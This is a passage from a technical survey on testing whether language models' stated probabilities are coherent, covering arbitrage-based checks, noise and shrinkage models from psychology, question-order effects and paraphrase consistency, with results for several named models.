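| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The mean residual averages the size of the errors over 90 items, while the persistent residual is calculated from squared errors over 83 instances. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so DeepSeek's persistent residual can exceed its mean residual when it is almost exactly right on most items but consistently wrong on a few, as it was here.

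GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, 0.26, and nearly the same noise. An evaluator who asked each question once would rate them as equally incoherent. Averaging over three wordings without a correction would separate them only slightly, with a typical residual of about 0.33 for GLM and 0.40 for Gemini. Subtracting σ²/3 brings these down to 0.11 and 0.28. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's scatter around nonzero values.

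Potash detects persistent incoherence in Gemini, because its interval excludes zero, but not in GLM. However, the intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the two models could have the same persistent residual. Setting negative results to zero biases the estimate upwards when the true value is near zero, so Potash relies on the intervals.

Noise also affects which models fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent residual of 0.08 is statistically clear, while Grok's, estimated at 0.21, is not, because Grok's answers vary much more. The test can therefore miss a larger inconsistency in a noisy model than it detects in a stable one.

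For most of the models, the persistent errors differ from item to item. Gemini's direct answers were on average 0.11 lower than its other answers implied, and Haiku's were 0.14 higher, but such average shifts explain at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual in every model except GLM. For the other models, applying the same correction to every answer would therefore remove little of the incoherence.

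The residuals were close to zero on the simpler calculations in which every number was given. They were largest on compound claims described only in words, where they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Every model usually passed the simpler check that the probabilities of the states of Z add up to 1.

Larger residuals also went with larger errors against the correct answer in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

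In a separate set of questions, a few mistakes were clearly not noise, even though each occurred in a single answer. Potash showed the models records of 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek answered 0.6735. Among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, 132 out of 196 kept their capacity, which matches DeepSeek's answer to four decimals. The technicians' choice depended on which production line the battery came from, and DeepSeek's answers to the other questions, which accounted for this, implied 0.605. The close match shows that the model wrongly used the raw share without adjusting for the production line.

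Potash made only one call for each question in each wording, so σ combines sampling noise and rewording noise, and GLM's 0.53 could come from either or both. Potash suggests that averaging several samples would reduce GLM's incoherence, but if the wording causes most of the variation, averaging repeated answers to one wording won't help much. Five calls per wording would separate the two sources, because variation within a wording measures sampling noise and any additional variation between wordings measures rewording noise.

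The three wordings are also very similar, so an error that persists across them might still disappear if the question were reworded more thoroughly. Any error that all three share counts as persistent, whatever its cause.

Using log-odds slightly changes the hypothesis from *m* = Mπ, because the average of the log-odds isn't the log-odds of the average. Suppose a model's direct answer is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half, and its other answers always imply 0.10. Its average quotes are coherent, but its average residual is −0.14. Some of the persistent residual could therefore come from noise in answers near 0 or 1.

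### Repeating the identical prompt

Andrews and Sarkar used their five rounds of answers from GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different random seed, to measure sampling noise. They averaged the quotes over one to five rounds before computing the profit. By convexity, this averaging can't raise the mean profit. If noise had been the main cause of the profit, averaging five rounds should have cut it by about half. It fell only modestly, since 95 percent of the answers never changed between rounds.

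This result is better evidence of incoherence than the confidence interval around the mean profit. That interval excludes zero, but so would the interval for a noisy model with coherent averages, because the arbitrage profit can never be negative.

The repeated answers don't measure rewording noise, because the prompt stayed the same. At temperature zero, a model that gives the tens digit 6 a probability of 0.51 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.49 will in principle always answer in the sixties, and an evaluator who only repeated the original prompt would measure no noise. A small change in wording could make 5 the more likely digit and move every answer into the fifties.

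Each of the 14 questions also has its own wording, so GPT-OSS-120B could make a different small error on each and repeat it in every round. Across questions, such errors can look as irregular as random noise, but averaging repeated answers leaves them unchanged. The evaluator has to reword the questions to find out whether the errors depend on the wording.

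## Distorted answers that averaging does not always repair

Averaging repeated answers removes errors that cancel out over many repetitions. But a forecaster's average answer can still differ from the underlying probability. The average answers may then create a sure loss even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. Psychologists worked out how this could happen in people before anyone tested language models for it.

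### Noise that pulls answers towards one half

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate a probability by counting memories. To judge how likely rain is, a person goes through *m* remembered days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability *d*. If it rained on a proportion *p* of the days, the person on average counts a fraction 1 − *d* of the rainy days and wrongly adds a fraction *d* of the dry ones. The average answer is therefore

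(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

If rain is rare, there are many dry days to miscount as rainy and few rainy days to miss, so the average answer is too high. If rain is common, the average answer is too low. The mistakes balance when the probability of rain is 0.5. Costello and Watts call this account "probability theory plus noise".

Suppose *d* is 0.1, and A and B cannot both happen.

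| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The average answers for A and B sum to 0.60, but the average answer for "A or B" is 0.50. A bettor who sells tickets on A and B and buys the ticket on "A or B" at these prices keeps 0.10, or 0.033 per unit staked, because the payouts cancel. With 100 memories, single answers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.03. Repeating the questions averages out that variation but does not reduce the bettor's 0.10 gain.

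Some rules of probability still hold for the average answers. If a signed sum of probabilities should equal *K*, and *c* is the number of plus signs minus the number of minus signs, the average answers miss *K* by *d*(*c* − 2*K*). For an event and its complement, *c* is 2 and *K* is 1, so the error is zero. The error is also zero for P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, because *c* and *K* are both zero. But for the rule in the table, P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0, *c* is 1 and *K* is 0, so the error is *d*.

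An evaluator can look for this pattern in a model's averaged quotes. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four ranges of a share's return and *d* is 0.1, its average answers are 0.3 for each range, 0.7 for each range's complement and 0.5 for any two ranges together. These are the quotes listed earlier, which pass all seven complement checks and still lose 0.05 per unit staked.

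On those 14 questions, the bettor always makes a profit of exactly *d*/2 against the average answers by selling a ticket on each of the four ranges. He cannot earn more, because mixing the underlying distribution with an even one, in proportions 1 − 2*d* and 2*d*, gives a coherent list within *d*/2 of every answer. To produce the bettor's mean profit of 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B, *d* would have to be only 0.004. To produce his 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, it would have to be about 0.4, which would put all of that model's average answers between 0.4 and 0.6. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, such answers would have a Brier score of about 0.23, worse than the score of any of the fifteen models in that study. This distortion therefore can't explain all of Mistral's loss.

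Costello and Watts tested the pattern on people. In one experiment, 66 students estimated the chances of weather events in Ireland, such as "cold", "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy". Each combination below should equal zero. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Combination of answers | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −0.039 |
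| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 0.038 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | *d* | 0.254 |
| (A and not B) + (A and B) − A | *d* | 0.265 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2*d* | 0.487 |

The last three rows all suggest a *d* of about 0.25, which would halve every answer's distance from 0.5. Students with a higher estimated *d* also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, giving "A and B" a higher number than A or B alone (the correlation was 0.57).

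The first two rows fit less well. Costello and Watts pool them and get an average of almost exactly zero, but each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain in *The Bayesian Sampler* that a later version of the theory assumes more misreading for compound events such as "A and B". The errors in the first two rows then no longer cancel exactly. The extra noise can also push the average answer for "A and B" above the average for A. A single *d* below one half cannot do this, because it keeps the average answers in the same order as the underlying probabilities.

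The pattern could have causes other than misreading, because anything that moves all answers the same fraction of the way towards 0.5 produces it. For example, a person who answers 0.5 to every question fits it exactly, with *d* equal to 0.5.

### Shrinkage as a correction for small samples

Zhu and colleagues explain the same pull towards 0.5 as a sensible way to handle limited evidence. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person recalls or imagines *N* cases, and the event happens in *S* of them. Reporting *S*/*N* would be rash when *N* is small. Someone who pictures a single throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, would have to call a hit certain. The person instead adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not, and reports

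(*S* + β)/(*N* + 2β).

This is the posterior mean for a Bayesian whose prior treats the event and its complement alike. With β = 1, the coconut thrower answers two thirds instead of one.

Over many repetitions, the average answer is the same as in the noise model, with *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). With eight cases and β = 1, *d* is 0.1, so the averages are again 0.26, 0.34 and 0.50. Reporting *S*/*N* would make the average answers coherent, but single answers would usually be less accurate. For an event with a probability of 0.3 and eight cases, the correction reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.16 to 0.14, but at a probability of 0.02 it raises the error from 0.05 to 0.10. Zhu and colleagues consider the gain in accuracy worth the loss of coherence, because a person who draws new samples for each question will rarely give coherent single answers anyway.

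The two models differ in how much repeated answers vary. In Costello and Watts's original version, the person goes through every memory each time, and the variance is the same for all events. In the Bayesian sampler, an event with an average answer of μ has a variance of

[μ(1 − μ) − *d*(1 − *d*)]/*N*.

This forms an inverted U when plotted against μ, highest at 0.5 and falling to zero at *d* and 1 − *d*. But the noise model also produces an inverted U if the person draws a new sample of memories for each question, so we cannot tell them apart by the shape alone.

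Conditional probabilities are a better way to tell the noise model from the Bayesian sampler. In the noise model, a person who estimates P(A given B) can misread both events, but the errors preserve certain rules, such as P(A given B)P(B) = P(B given A)P(A). The Bayesian sampler shrinks conditional probabilities in the same way as other probabilities, which can break these rules when A and B are strongly related.

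Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about weather in England using two pairs of words with similar meanings, "icy" and "frosty" for rare weather and "normal" and "typical" for common weather. For each pair, they combined the answers in four ways. The noise model predicts that all eight combinations average zero, while the Bayesian sampler predicts positive values for the rare pair and negative values for the common pair. Seven of the eight clearly differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also fitted the average answers best for 40 of the 59 people. However, when Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to the full spread of each person's answers, neither was clearly better unless they assumed small samples.

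### The same checks on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) were the first to apply these checks to language models, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 on 12 pairs of weather events and 12 pairs of political and social ones, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair they asked about A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". The models had to reply with only a number. Zhu and Griffiths used temperatures of zero and one, and submitted each prompt five times at temperature one.

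They combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero. As in people, the errors were larger in sums where plus signs outnumbered minus signs by more. The larger model in each family made smaller errors and varied less between repetitions, but no model was fully coherent. Repeated answers also varied most when their average was near 0.5, and less when it was closer to 0 or 1.

These results suggest that the models' answers shrank towards 0.5, but they don't show why. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler, though they concede that their data can't distinguish it from the noise model. They asked for no conditional probabilities, for which the two accounts predict different answers. Some of the wording may also have misled the models. One pair was "normal" and "typical", and Zhu and colleagues had already noted that people may take "or" between near-synonyms to introduce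 a second name for the same thing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* adds that the test covers only two events at a time.

All four models are now old. The closest thing to a replication on current models is Potash's test of the law of total probability, and its results don't look like shrinkage. If every answer about the textile plant, including the conditional ones, shrank with a *d* of 0.1, the direct answer would average 0.346, and the other average answers would imply 0.335. This gap of 0.045 in log-odds is far below the typical persistent residuals of 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.35 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

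The errors also differ in direction between models, which is evidence against a single distortion common to all of them. On compound claims described only in words, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were on average 0.19 higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's were 0.32 lower. If both models started from similar probabilities, shrinkage would have moved their gaps in the same direction. Potash suggests that such errors come from each model's own training. The models' probabilities for the possible states of a hidden factor usually added up to 1, but this is weak evidence either way about shrinkage, because most of these factors had only two states, and shrinkage does not change the sum of two complementary probabilities.

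### Stating the likeliest answer

Zhu and Griffiths also suggest why language models might behave like the Bayesian sampler. They treat a model's prediction of the next word as an average over possible values of the event's probability, weighted by how plausible each value is. A model at temperature zero outputs the most plausible value. Zhu and Griffiths approximate this value by the average of all the values to arrive at the sampler's formula.

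The approximation can be poor. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, for example, Goldstein imagines a model that spreads its token probabilities over three hypotheses about how likely two mutually exclusive events, A and B, are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
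| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The first, with a weight of 0.4, supplies the likeliest answer for A and for B. The other two both assign 30 percent to "A or B", and their combined weight of 0.6 makes that the likeliest answer to the third question. In separate sessions, the model therefore gives 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for "A or B".

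Goldstein then has the model play a casino game in which it names the price at which it would either buy or sell a bet that pays 100 dollars. If it answers the same way, it buys A for 30 dollars and B for 40, and sells "A or B" for 30, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens. A person with the same three hypotheses would state the weighted averages, which are coherent because any mixture of probability distributions is a probability distribution.

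Goldstein's conclusion that the architecture of language models guarantees incoherence depends on several assumptions. One, which he calls semantic coherence, is that a model's token probabilities for different questions all reflect one set of opinions about the events. Real models can violate this. Goldstein mentions models that learned "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" but then could not answer "Who was the first woman in space?" He also considers a model that violates semantic coherence in a helpful way, by making its answer about "A or B" follow from its answers about A and B. He thinks training would discourage this because it would make the model predict text less accurately.

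Goldstein also assumes that no hypothesis has more than half the weight. If one does, its answers are always the likeliest, so the model's answers are coherent. He argues that models will usually be uncertain enough for this assumption to hold, because training penalises extreme predictions and text about probabilities is as varied as other text.

GPT-OSS-120B's share-price forecasts are evidence against this, at least for that model, because 95 percent of them never changed over five rounds. If no answer to a question had a probability above two thirds, five independent answers would match at most 14 percent of the time, so nearly every question must have had an answer with a probability above that. When the most likely answers about A, B and "A or B" each have a probability above two thirds, at least one hypothesis must produce all three, which makes them coherent. The model's small remaining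 incoherence on such sets of questions therefore needs another explanation, such as a failure of semantic coherence. Goldstein's assumption is more plausible for vague questions. For six of the seven models in Potash's test, answers varied more when the prompt used words instead of numbers.

Finally, the example works only if the model states its most likely answer. Goldstein says that sampling makes matters worse, and for single answers he is right. At temperature one, this model's three answers would add up correctly only 17 percent of the time. But their averages would approach 21, 25 and 46 percent, which are coherent. With 100 answers to each question, the average for "A or B" would typically differ from the sum of the other two by about 2 percentage points. At temperature zero, the model would answer 30, 40 and 30 percent however often the evaluator repeated the questions.

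Other temperatures do not work as well. At 0.5, sampling squares each token probability and rescales the results, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. The averages would then be about 22, 27 and 42 percent, a gap of nearly seven percentage points. Goldstein notes that ChatGPT samples only from the more likely tokens, which can bias the averages in a similar way. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can avoid the problem by computing the weighted averages directly.

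### Round numbers

About 55 percent of the answers in Costello and Watts's experiments were rounded to multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 100. If a language model rounds similarly, averaging helps only if its answers vary before rounding. Suppose a model assigns six candidates equal probabilities of winning an election and always rounds to the nearest 0.05. It gives 0.15 for each, a total of 0.90, however often the evaluator asks. A bettor who buys all six tickets earns 0.017 per unit staked. As with rounding to four decimals, the profit per unit staked that rounding creates from a coherent list can't exceed half a rounding step, or 0.025 here.

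If the unrounded answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.03, some would round down to 0.15 and others up to 0.20, and the average would be very close to the correct 0.167. Similarly, when Costello and Watts simulated noisy answers to their four-part sum, A + B − (A and B) − (A or B), rounding to steps of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 made almost no difference to the distribution of the results.

Averaging rounded answers can increase the number of violations an evaluator counts. In another simulation by Costello and Watts, with answers rounded to multiples of 0.1, "A and B" was rated more probable than the less likely of its two parts in 16 percent of single comparisons, but in 19 percent after averaging two answers to each question. They attribute the increase to ties, which don't count as violations and are common among rounded answers but less common among averages. Averaging cannot raise the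 bettor's mean profit in this way.

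## Question order and shared conversations

When questions share a conversation, the software sends the earlier questions and answers to the model with each new question. The model can then keep its answers consistent by adjusting each quoted probability to fit the last.

### Earlier answers as text

An earlier answer can influence a later one even if it contains no evidence. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, paired yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and measured how much it changed the odds of a "Yes" to the second. In all 22 open-weight models, most of the effect ran through a single pattern of internal activity shared across topics. Removing that pattern left at most 17 percent of the effect. The influence does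 not always favour agreement. In one small Qwen model, pushing the pattern towards "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for 96 percent of questions. Because the experiment used one-word answers, we can't infer from it how far a stated probability would move.

Numerical answers also let the model do arithmetic. In Goldstein's example of two mutually exclusive events, a model that can see its answers of 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B can add them to get 70 percent, the only coherent answer for "A or B". Andrews and Sarkar's 14 quotes about a share depend on only three probabilities, so a model could pick those almost at random, calculate the rest and still be coherent.

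Matching earlier answers can also make a forecast worse. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to the four return ranges in turn and gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for the first three. The last range is a rise of at least one standard deviation. To stay coherent, the model must give it a probability of 0, although it might have given 0.16 in a separate session.

### Two orders, two prices

Suppose a model answers two questions in one conversation, and the evaluator then repeats the test in a new conversation with the questions reversed.

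| First question | Quote for A | Quote for "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Not A | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each conversation is coherent on its own. But a bettor can sell the model a ticket on A for 0.60 in the first conversation and buy an identical ticket from it for 0.45 in the second. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 0.15 whether or not A occurs, or 0.075 per unit staked.

The bettor could make the same profit from the first answer in each conversation by selling the model a bet on A for 0.60 and a bet on "not A" for 0.55. He would collect 1.15 and pay out 1. The two profits are equal because the model computed each second answer by subtracting the first from 1. No earlier answer influences the first one, so the model would give the same answer in a separate session. Asking both questions in one conversation, in either order, therefore hides an inconsistency that separate sessions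 would reveal.

### Asking separately and asking together

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on scenarios built from a question collection called ForecastBench. When the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, models mostly failed more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. When the researchers kept the earlier questions and answers in the chat, the violation rate fell for all three models. Gemini's rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma 4 31B failed one scenario in 30.

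The researchers conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but have no lasting common representation to draw on across chats. The results support the first claim better than the second, because random noise would produce the same contrast between separate and shared chats. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any mismatch as a failure, so noise alone could cause many of the failures in separate chats. In a shared chat, the model can carry the error in its first answer into the second, so the pair passes.

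A model can also pass these scenarios easily by matching its answers to its earlier ones. For two descriptions of one event, it only has to repeat its probability. For nested events, the six thresholds run from the broadest event to the narrowest, so a model passes if it never raises its probability.

Andrews and Sarkar put several questions into one prompt, so that GPT-OSS-120B received all of them before answering any. The mean arbitrage profit fell when each prompt contained an event and its complement, but rose when each contained two loosely related events. With all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell nearly to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

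Sharing a prompt is therefore not enough to make answers coherent. In the loosely related pairs, neither event included the other, so almost any two probabilities would have been consistent. The second question gave the model little to check its first answer against, but its text could still shift that answer. With an event and its complement, the model has to make the two probabilities sum to one. The full list contains every relation among the events, and a model that reasons before replying can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the rest.

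Andrews and Sarkar take the result as a sign that training models to think through related events might make their answers to single questions more coherent. But they computed the profit separately for each pass, so it would have been near zero in both even if the model had used a different distribution in each.

Other experiments changed only the order. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude how probable a piece of evidence would be under a hypothesis. The models' probability estimates changed substantially depending on whether this question came before or after the questions about the hypothesis itself. But in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), where OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that a game would end in a draw and the chance that the first player would win if it did not, swapping the questions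 hardly changed the payoff predictions computed from the answers. One possible reason is that any answer to one of o3's questions is compatible with any answer to the other, whereas Bayes' rule connects the probabilities in the first experiment.

### Are the offers open at the same time?

Walley's criterion treats all the quotes in a set as offers that a bettor can accept together. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three wagers that lose an agent two cents in every outcome, but the third is not available at the same time as the first two. He calls this a *diachronic* Dutch book (one spread over time). Such a book is weaker evidence of incoherence, because the agent may have had a good reason to change its mind between wagers.

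Quotes within a conversation have the same problem. Suppose a model quotes 0.60 for A and, several questions later, 0.55 for "not A". If the bettor has already sold it a ticket on A, he can sell it one on "not A" and gain 0.15 whether or not A is true. But the later quote may be a correction. After working through the questions in between, the model may put A at 0.45 and would then no longer pay 0.60 for it. An evaluator can prevent this ambiguity by stating at the start that every quote stays open until the conversation ends. Asking the model to restate all its prices at the end would also work, but it would give the model another chance to make the numbers match.

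Separate sessions are closer to simultaneous offers. The model does not change between sessions, and a bettor can open two at once and get a price of 0.60 in one and 0.45 in the other.

### When an earlier question is information

Two offers can be open at the same time and still rest on different information. If a user mentions a profit warning before asking about a share, the model should quote that user a lower probability of a rise, and the evaluator should not group this quote with quotes to users who mentioned nothing. Even a question with no added context can be informative, because someone who asks whether a company will still be listed next year may have a reason to doubt it.

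An earlier question can also change how people understand a later one. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50 percent said yes when his question came first and 57 percent when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 percent when his question came first and 60 percent when it came second. People may have judged the second politician by comparison with the first, in which case the two groups were answering slightly different questions.

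If the evaluator decides the order by tossing a coin, the order cannot contain information about A. Coherence still allows the model to give A a probability of 0.60 in one order and 0.45 in the other. The evaluator can call this a fault only by also assuming that the order is irrelevant to A. There is no good reason to reject that assumption if the model's information includes the coin toss.

The model's own earlier answers are not new evidence either. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a requirement based on this idea. They gave models data from a simple known process, had the models generate further data points, and checked whether the models' predictions changed on average.

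Suppose a model gives the next patient in a drug trial a 0.5 chance of recovering. It then invents a result for a patient, and that result is a recovery half the time. If its estimate moves to 0.6 after an invented recovery and 0.4 after an invented failure, the average is still 0.5, as it should be. If the estimate moves to 0.65 and 0.45 instead, the average rises to 0.55, although the model has received no new data about the drug.

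Falck and colleagues found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, predictions were stable over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones. These models are old, and they were continuing a data series rather than stating probabilities. But the requirement also applies to quotes. If a model's average quote for A is 0.60 in a new session but 0.45 after it has answered a question about "not A", the quote has changed because of the model's own answer, which added no evidence.

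### The model or the conversation

Who made the offers also affects whether the bettor's 0.15 profit reveals a fault. Two people who put the chance of rain at 0.60 and 0.45 offer him the same profit between them, though each may be coherent. If each conversation is a separate agent, a sure loss across conversations shows only that the agents disagree.

Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. His argument that language models are bound to be incoherent concerns separate sessions. Within one context, he sees no barrier in principle to coherence, because each answer can take account of the earlier ones. He compares this with "resolute" choosers, who stick to an earlier choice even when they now prefer something else. It is then unclear whether the context agent's first answers gave it coherent beliefs, or whether its beliefs are incoherent and it follows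 its earlier answers instead. Chalmers also favours the conversation, arguing in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or its hardware.

The comparison with two people is limited because people who disagree usually have different evidence or experience, whereas the two conversations in the example come from the same model with the same facts and differ only in the order of the questions. The company that provides the model is also responsible for all of its conversations. Similarly, a bookmaker whose branches quote different prices on the same race can lose money even if each clerk's prices are coherent.

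An evaluator can choose which unit to test based on the intended use, without settling this dispute. If users arrive in separate sessions, as in Andrews and Sarkar's baseline, it matters whether the prices agree across sessions. The single-dialogue test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* is meant for a research assistant that keeps its hypotheses, evidence and probabilities in one long chat. Passing that test is only weak evidence that two scientists who open separate chats will get compatible numbers.

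### Fixing, randomising or averaging the order

In a shared conversation, a fixed question order makes the test easy to repeat and gives every model the same task. But the result holds only for that order, and some orders are easier than others, such as the one in which the thresholds always ran from broad to narrow. Andrews and Sarkar randomised the order of the events in their grouped prompts so that no single order could determine the result. Randomising also adds variation to the quotes, so the evaluator has to record each order and repeat it several times to distinguish its effect from sampling noise.

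Averaging predictions over orders makes them more accurate. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, studied prompts that list examples in different orders. They scored predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and measured excess loss relative to an ideal Bayesian forecaster. They proved that the expected excess loss from using one random order equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a term that is never negative.

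In the example with two orders, the average quote for A is 0.525. Using this average instead of the quote from a randomly chosen order lowers the expected log loss from 0.655 to 0.644 if A happens, and from 0.757 to 0.744 if it does not. A gap of 15 percentage points between the orders therefore reduces the forecaster's accuracy only slightly, although it gives the bettor a guaranteed profit.

Chlon and colleagues measure how much dependence on order harms a model's predictions, rather than treating it as proof that the model is far from Bayesian. They average only over orders that leave the task unchanged, which excludes cases where an earlier item changes the meaning of a later one. After 256 observations of a two-valued variable, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions had an expected excess loss of only 0.020 bits, after a small adjustment that kept every probability above zero.

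Averaging can be the wrong choice for detecting a sure loss, because the average of two coherent lists of probabilities is always coherent, even when the lists disagree.

| Treatment of the two conversations in the example | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Use one order only | 0 |
| Compute the profit for each order, then average the profits | 0 |
| Average the quotes, then compute the profit | 0 |
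| Use only the first answer from each conversation | 0.075 |
| Put all four quotes into one set | 0.075 |

In their experiments with two stocks, Andrews and Sarkar ran every query twice, swapping the roles of stock A and stock B the second time, and averaged the two profits. This stops the labels from favouring one stock, but it would not reveal whether a model gave a different coherent list in each version.

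Averaging across the two question orders can also misrepresent the model's answers in both. Kang measured the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a small Qwen model that answered pairs of questions in both orders. When the model judged the items directly, its answers were almost certain for 17 of the 18 pairs, and some switched to the opposite near-certain answer when the order changed. Averaging a near-certain "yes" with a near-certain "no" gives about 0.5, which suggests uncertainty that the model didn't show in either order. The choice of answer labels also affected some results. Kang recommends balancing the labels and checking for near-certain answers before interpreting an order effect.

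Fourteen questions have about 87 billion possible orders, so an evaluator can try only a few. One design uses 14 conversations, starting with a single list and moving the first question to the end for each new conversation, so that every question appears once in every position. The first answers from the 14 conversations make up a complete separate-session test. Adding the later answers to the same set shows how much more a bettor could earn from the effects of order.

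## Wording, format and irrelevant context

An evaluator can ask the same question in other words, in another language or after an irrelevant remark, and the model's stated probability may change each time. Whether such a change exposes the model to a sure loss depends on which descriptions the evaluator counts as describing the same event.

### One event, one price

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.62 to "the share's return will be negative tomorrow" and 0.50 to "tomorrow, the share's return will be below zero". A bettor sells the model a ticket on the first statement for 0.62 and buys one on the second from it for 0.50. The payouts cancel, so he keeps 0.12, or 0.06 per unit staked.

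Economists call the requirement that rules this out the *law of one price*. If q(A; c) is the quote for event A under description c, then

q(A; c) = q(A; c′)

for any two descriptions c and c′ of A. When a model breaks this rule, the arbitrage profit on the two quotes is half the gap between them. Dragonevskiy lists the rule as a second condition for coherence, next to agreement with a probability distribution.

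Walley's criterion covers this requirement only after the evaluator has decided which descriptions describe the same event, because a gamble does not record the wording behind it. If the evaluator gives both sentences the same row in the matrix M, no probability distribution fits two different quotes, and the linear program finds the loss. If the evaluator treats them as unrelated events, M also includes outcomes in which one sentence is true and the other false, so any two quotes fit some distribution. The evaluator cannot tell from the model's quotes which version of M is right.

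Andrews suggests generating the formal problem first and then writing several descriptions of it, so that the evaluator knows in advance that the descriptions are equivalent. Any guaranteed loss across the paraphrases then counts as a violation. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) applies the same standard to quantities by asking models for the same number using three paraphrases of the question.

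Asher and Bhar base this requirement on the idea that an ideal agent's probabilities belong to propositions, so two sentences that express the same proposition must get the same value. They also show that a probability distribution over strings of text cannot meet this condition for all logically equivalent sentences. But as with their argument about negation, this does not stop a model from stating the same number for two equivalent sentences.

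### Questions that only look the same

Statements as similar as "the share's return will be negative" and "the share price will fall" can describe different events, because a return usually includes dividends. On the day a share starts trading without its dividend, the price can fall while the return is positive.

Prediction markets have many such cases. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events listed on ten platforms. They describe each market by the set of outcomes in which it pays, which gives the same information as a row of M. Two markets are equivalent if these sets are identical. If one set lies inside the other, as when a question has a stricter threshold or an earlier deadline, the narrower market should cost the same or less.

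Two of the platforms offered bets on the highest temperature in New York. One used the weather station in Central Park and the other used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. Both the human annotator and the matching software misjudged this case. Questions that look the same can also differ in their deadlines or in their rules for cancelled or disputed events.

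Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the temperature in Central Park will exceed some threshold and 0.48 that the temperature at LaGuardia will exceed it. An evaluator who treated these as one event would report a profit of 0.06 per unit staked that no bettor could guarantee. The evaluator would do better to ask for a third probability, that exactly one of the two stations exceeds the threshold. To avoid a sure loss, the first two probabilities must differ by no more than the third. If the model gives 0.05 for the third, a bettor can sell it a ticket on the Central Park event and buy tickets on the other two events from it. The bettor then keeps at least 0.07 whatever happens, or 0.023 per unit staked.

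Even the markets that Gebele and Matthes judged equivalent typically stayed 2 to 4 percent away from prices that would rule out arbitrage after trading costs. This gap can arise without any trader being incoherent, because different people trade on each platform and anyone who wants to exploit the gap has to tie up money on both until the event resolves. Neither reason explains a gap between two probabilities stated by the same language model.

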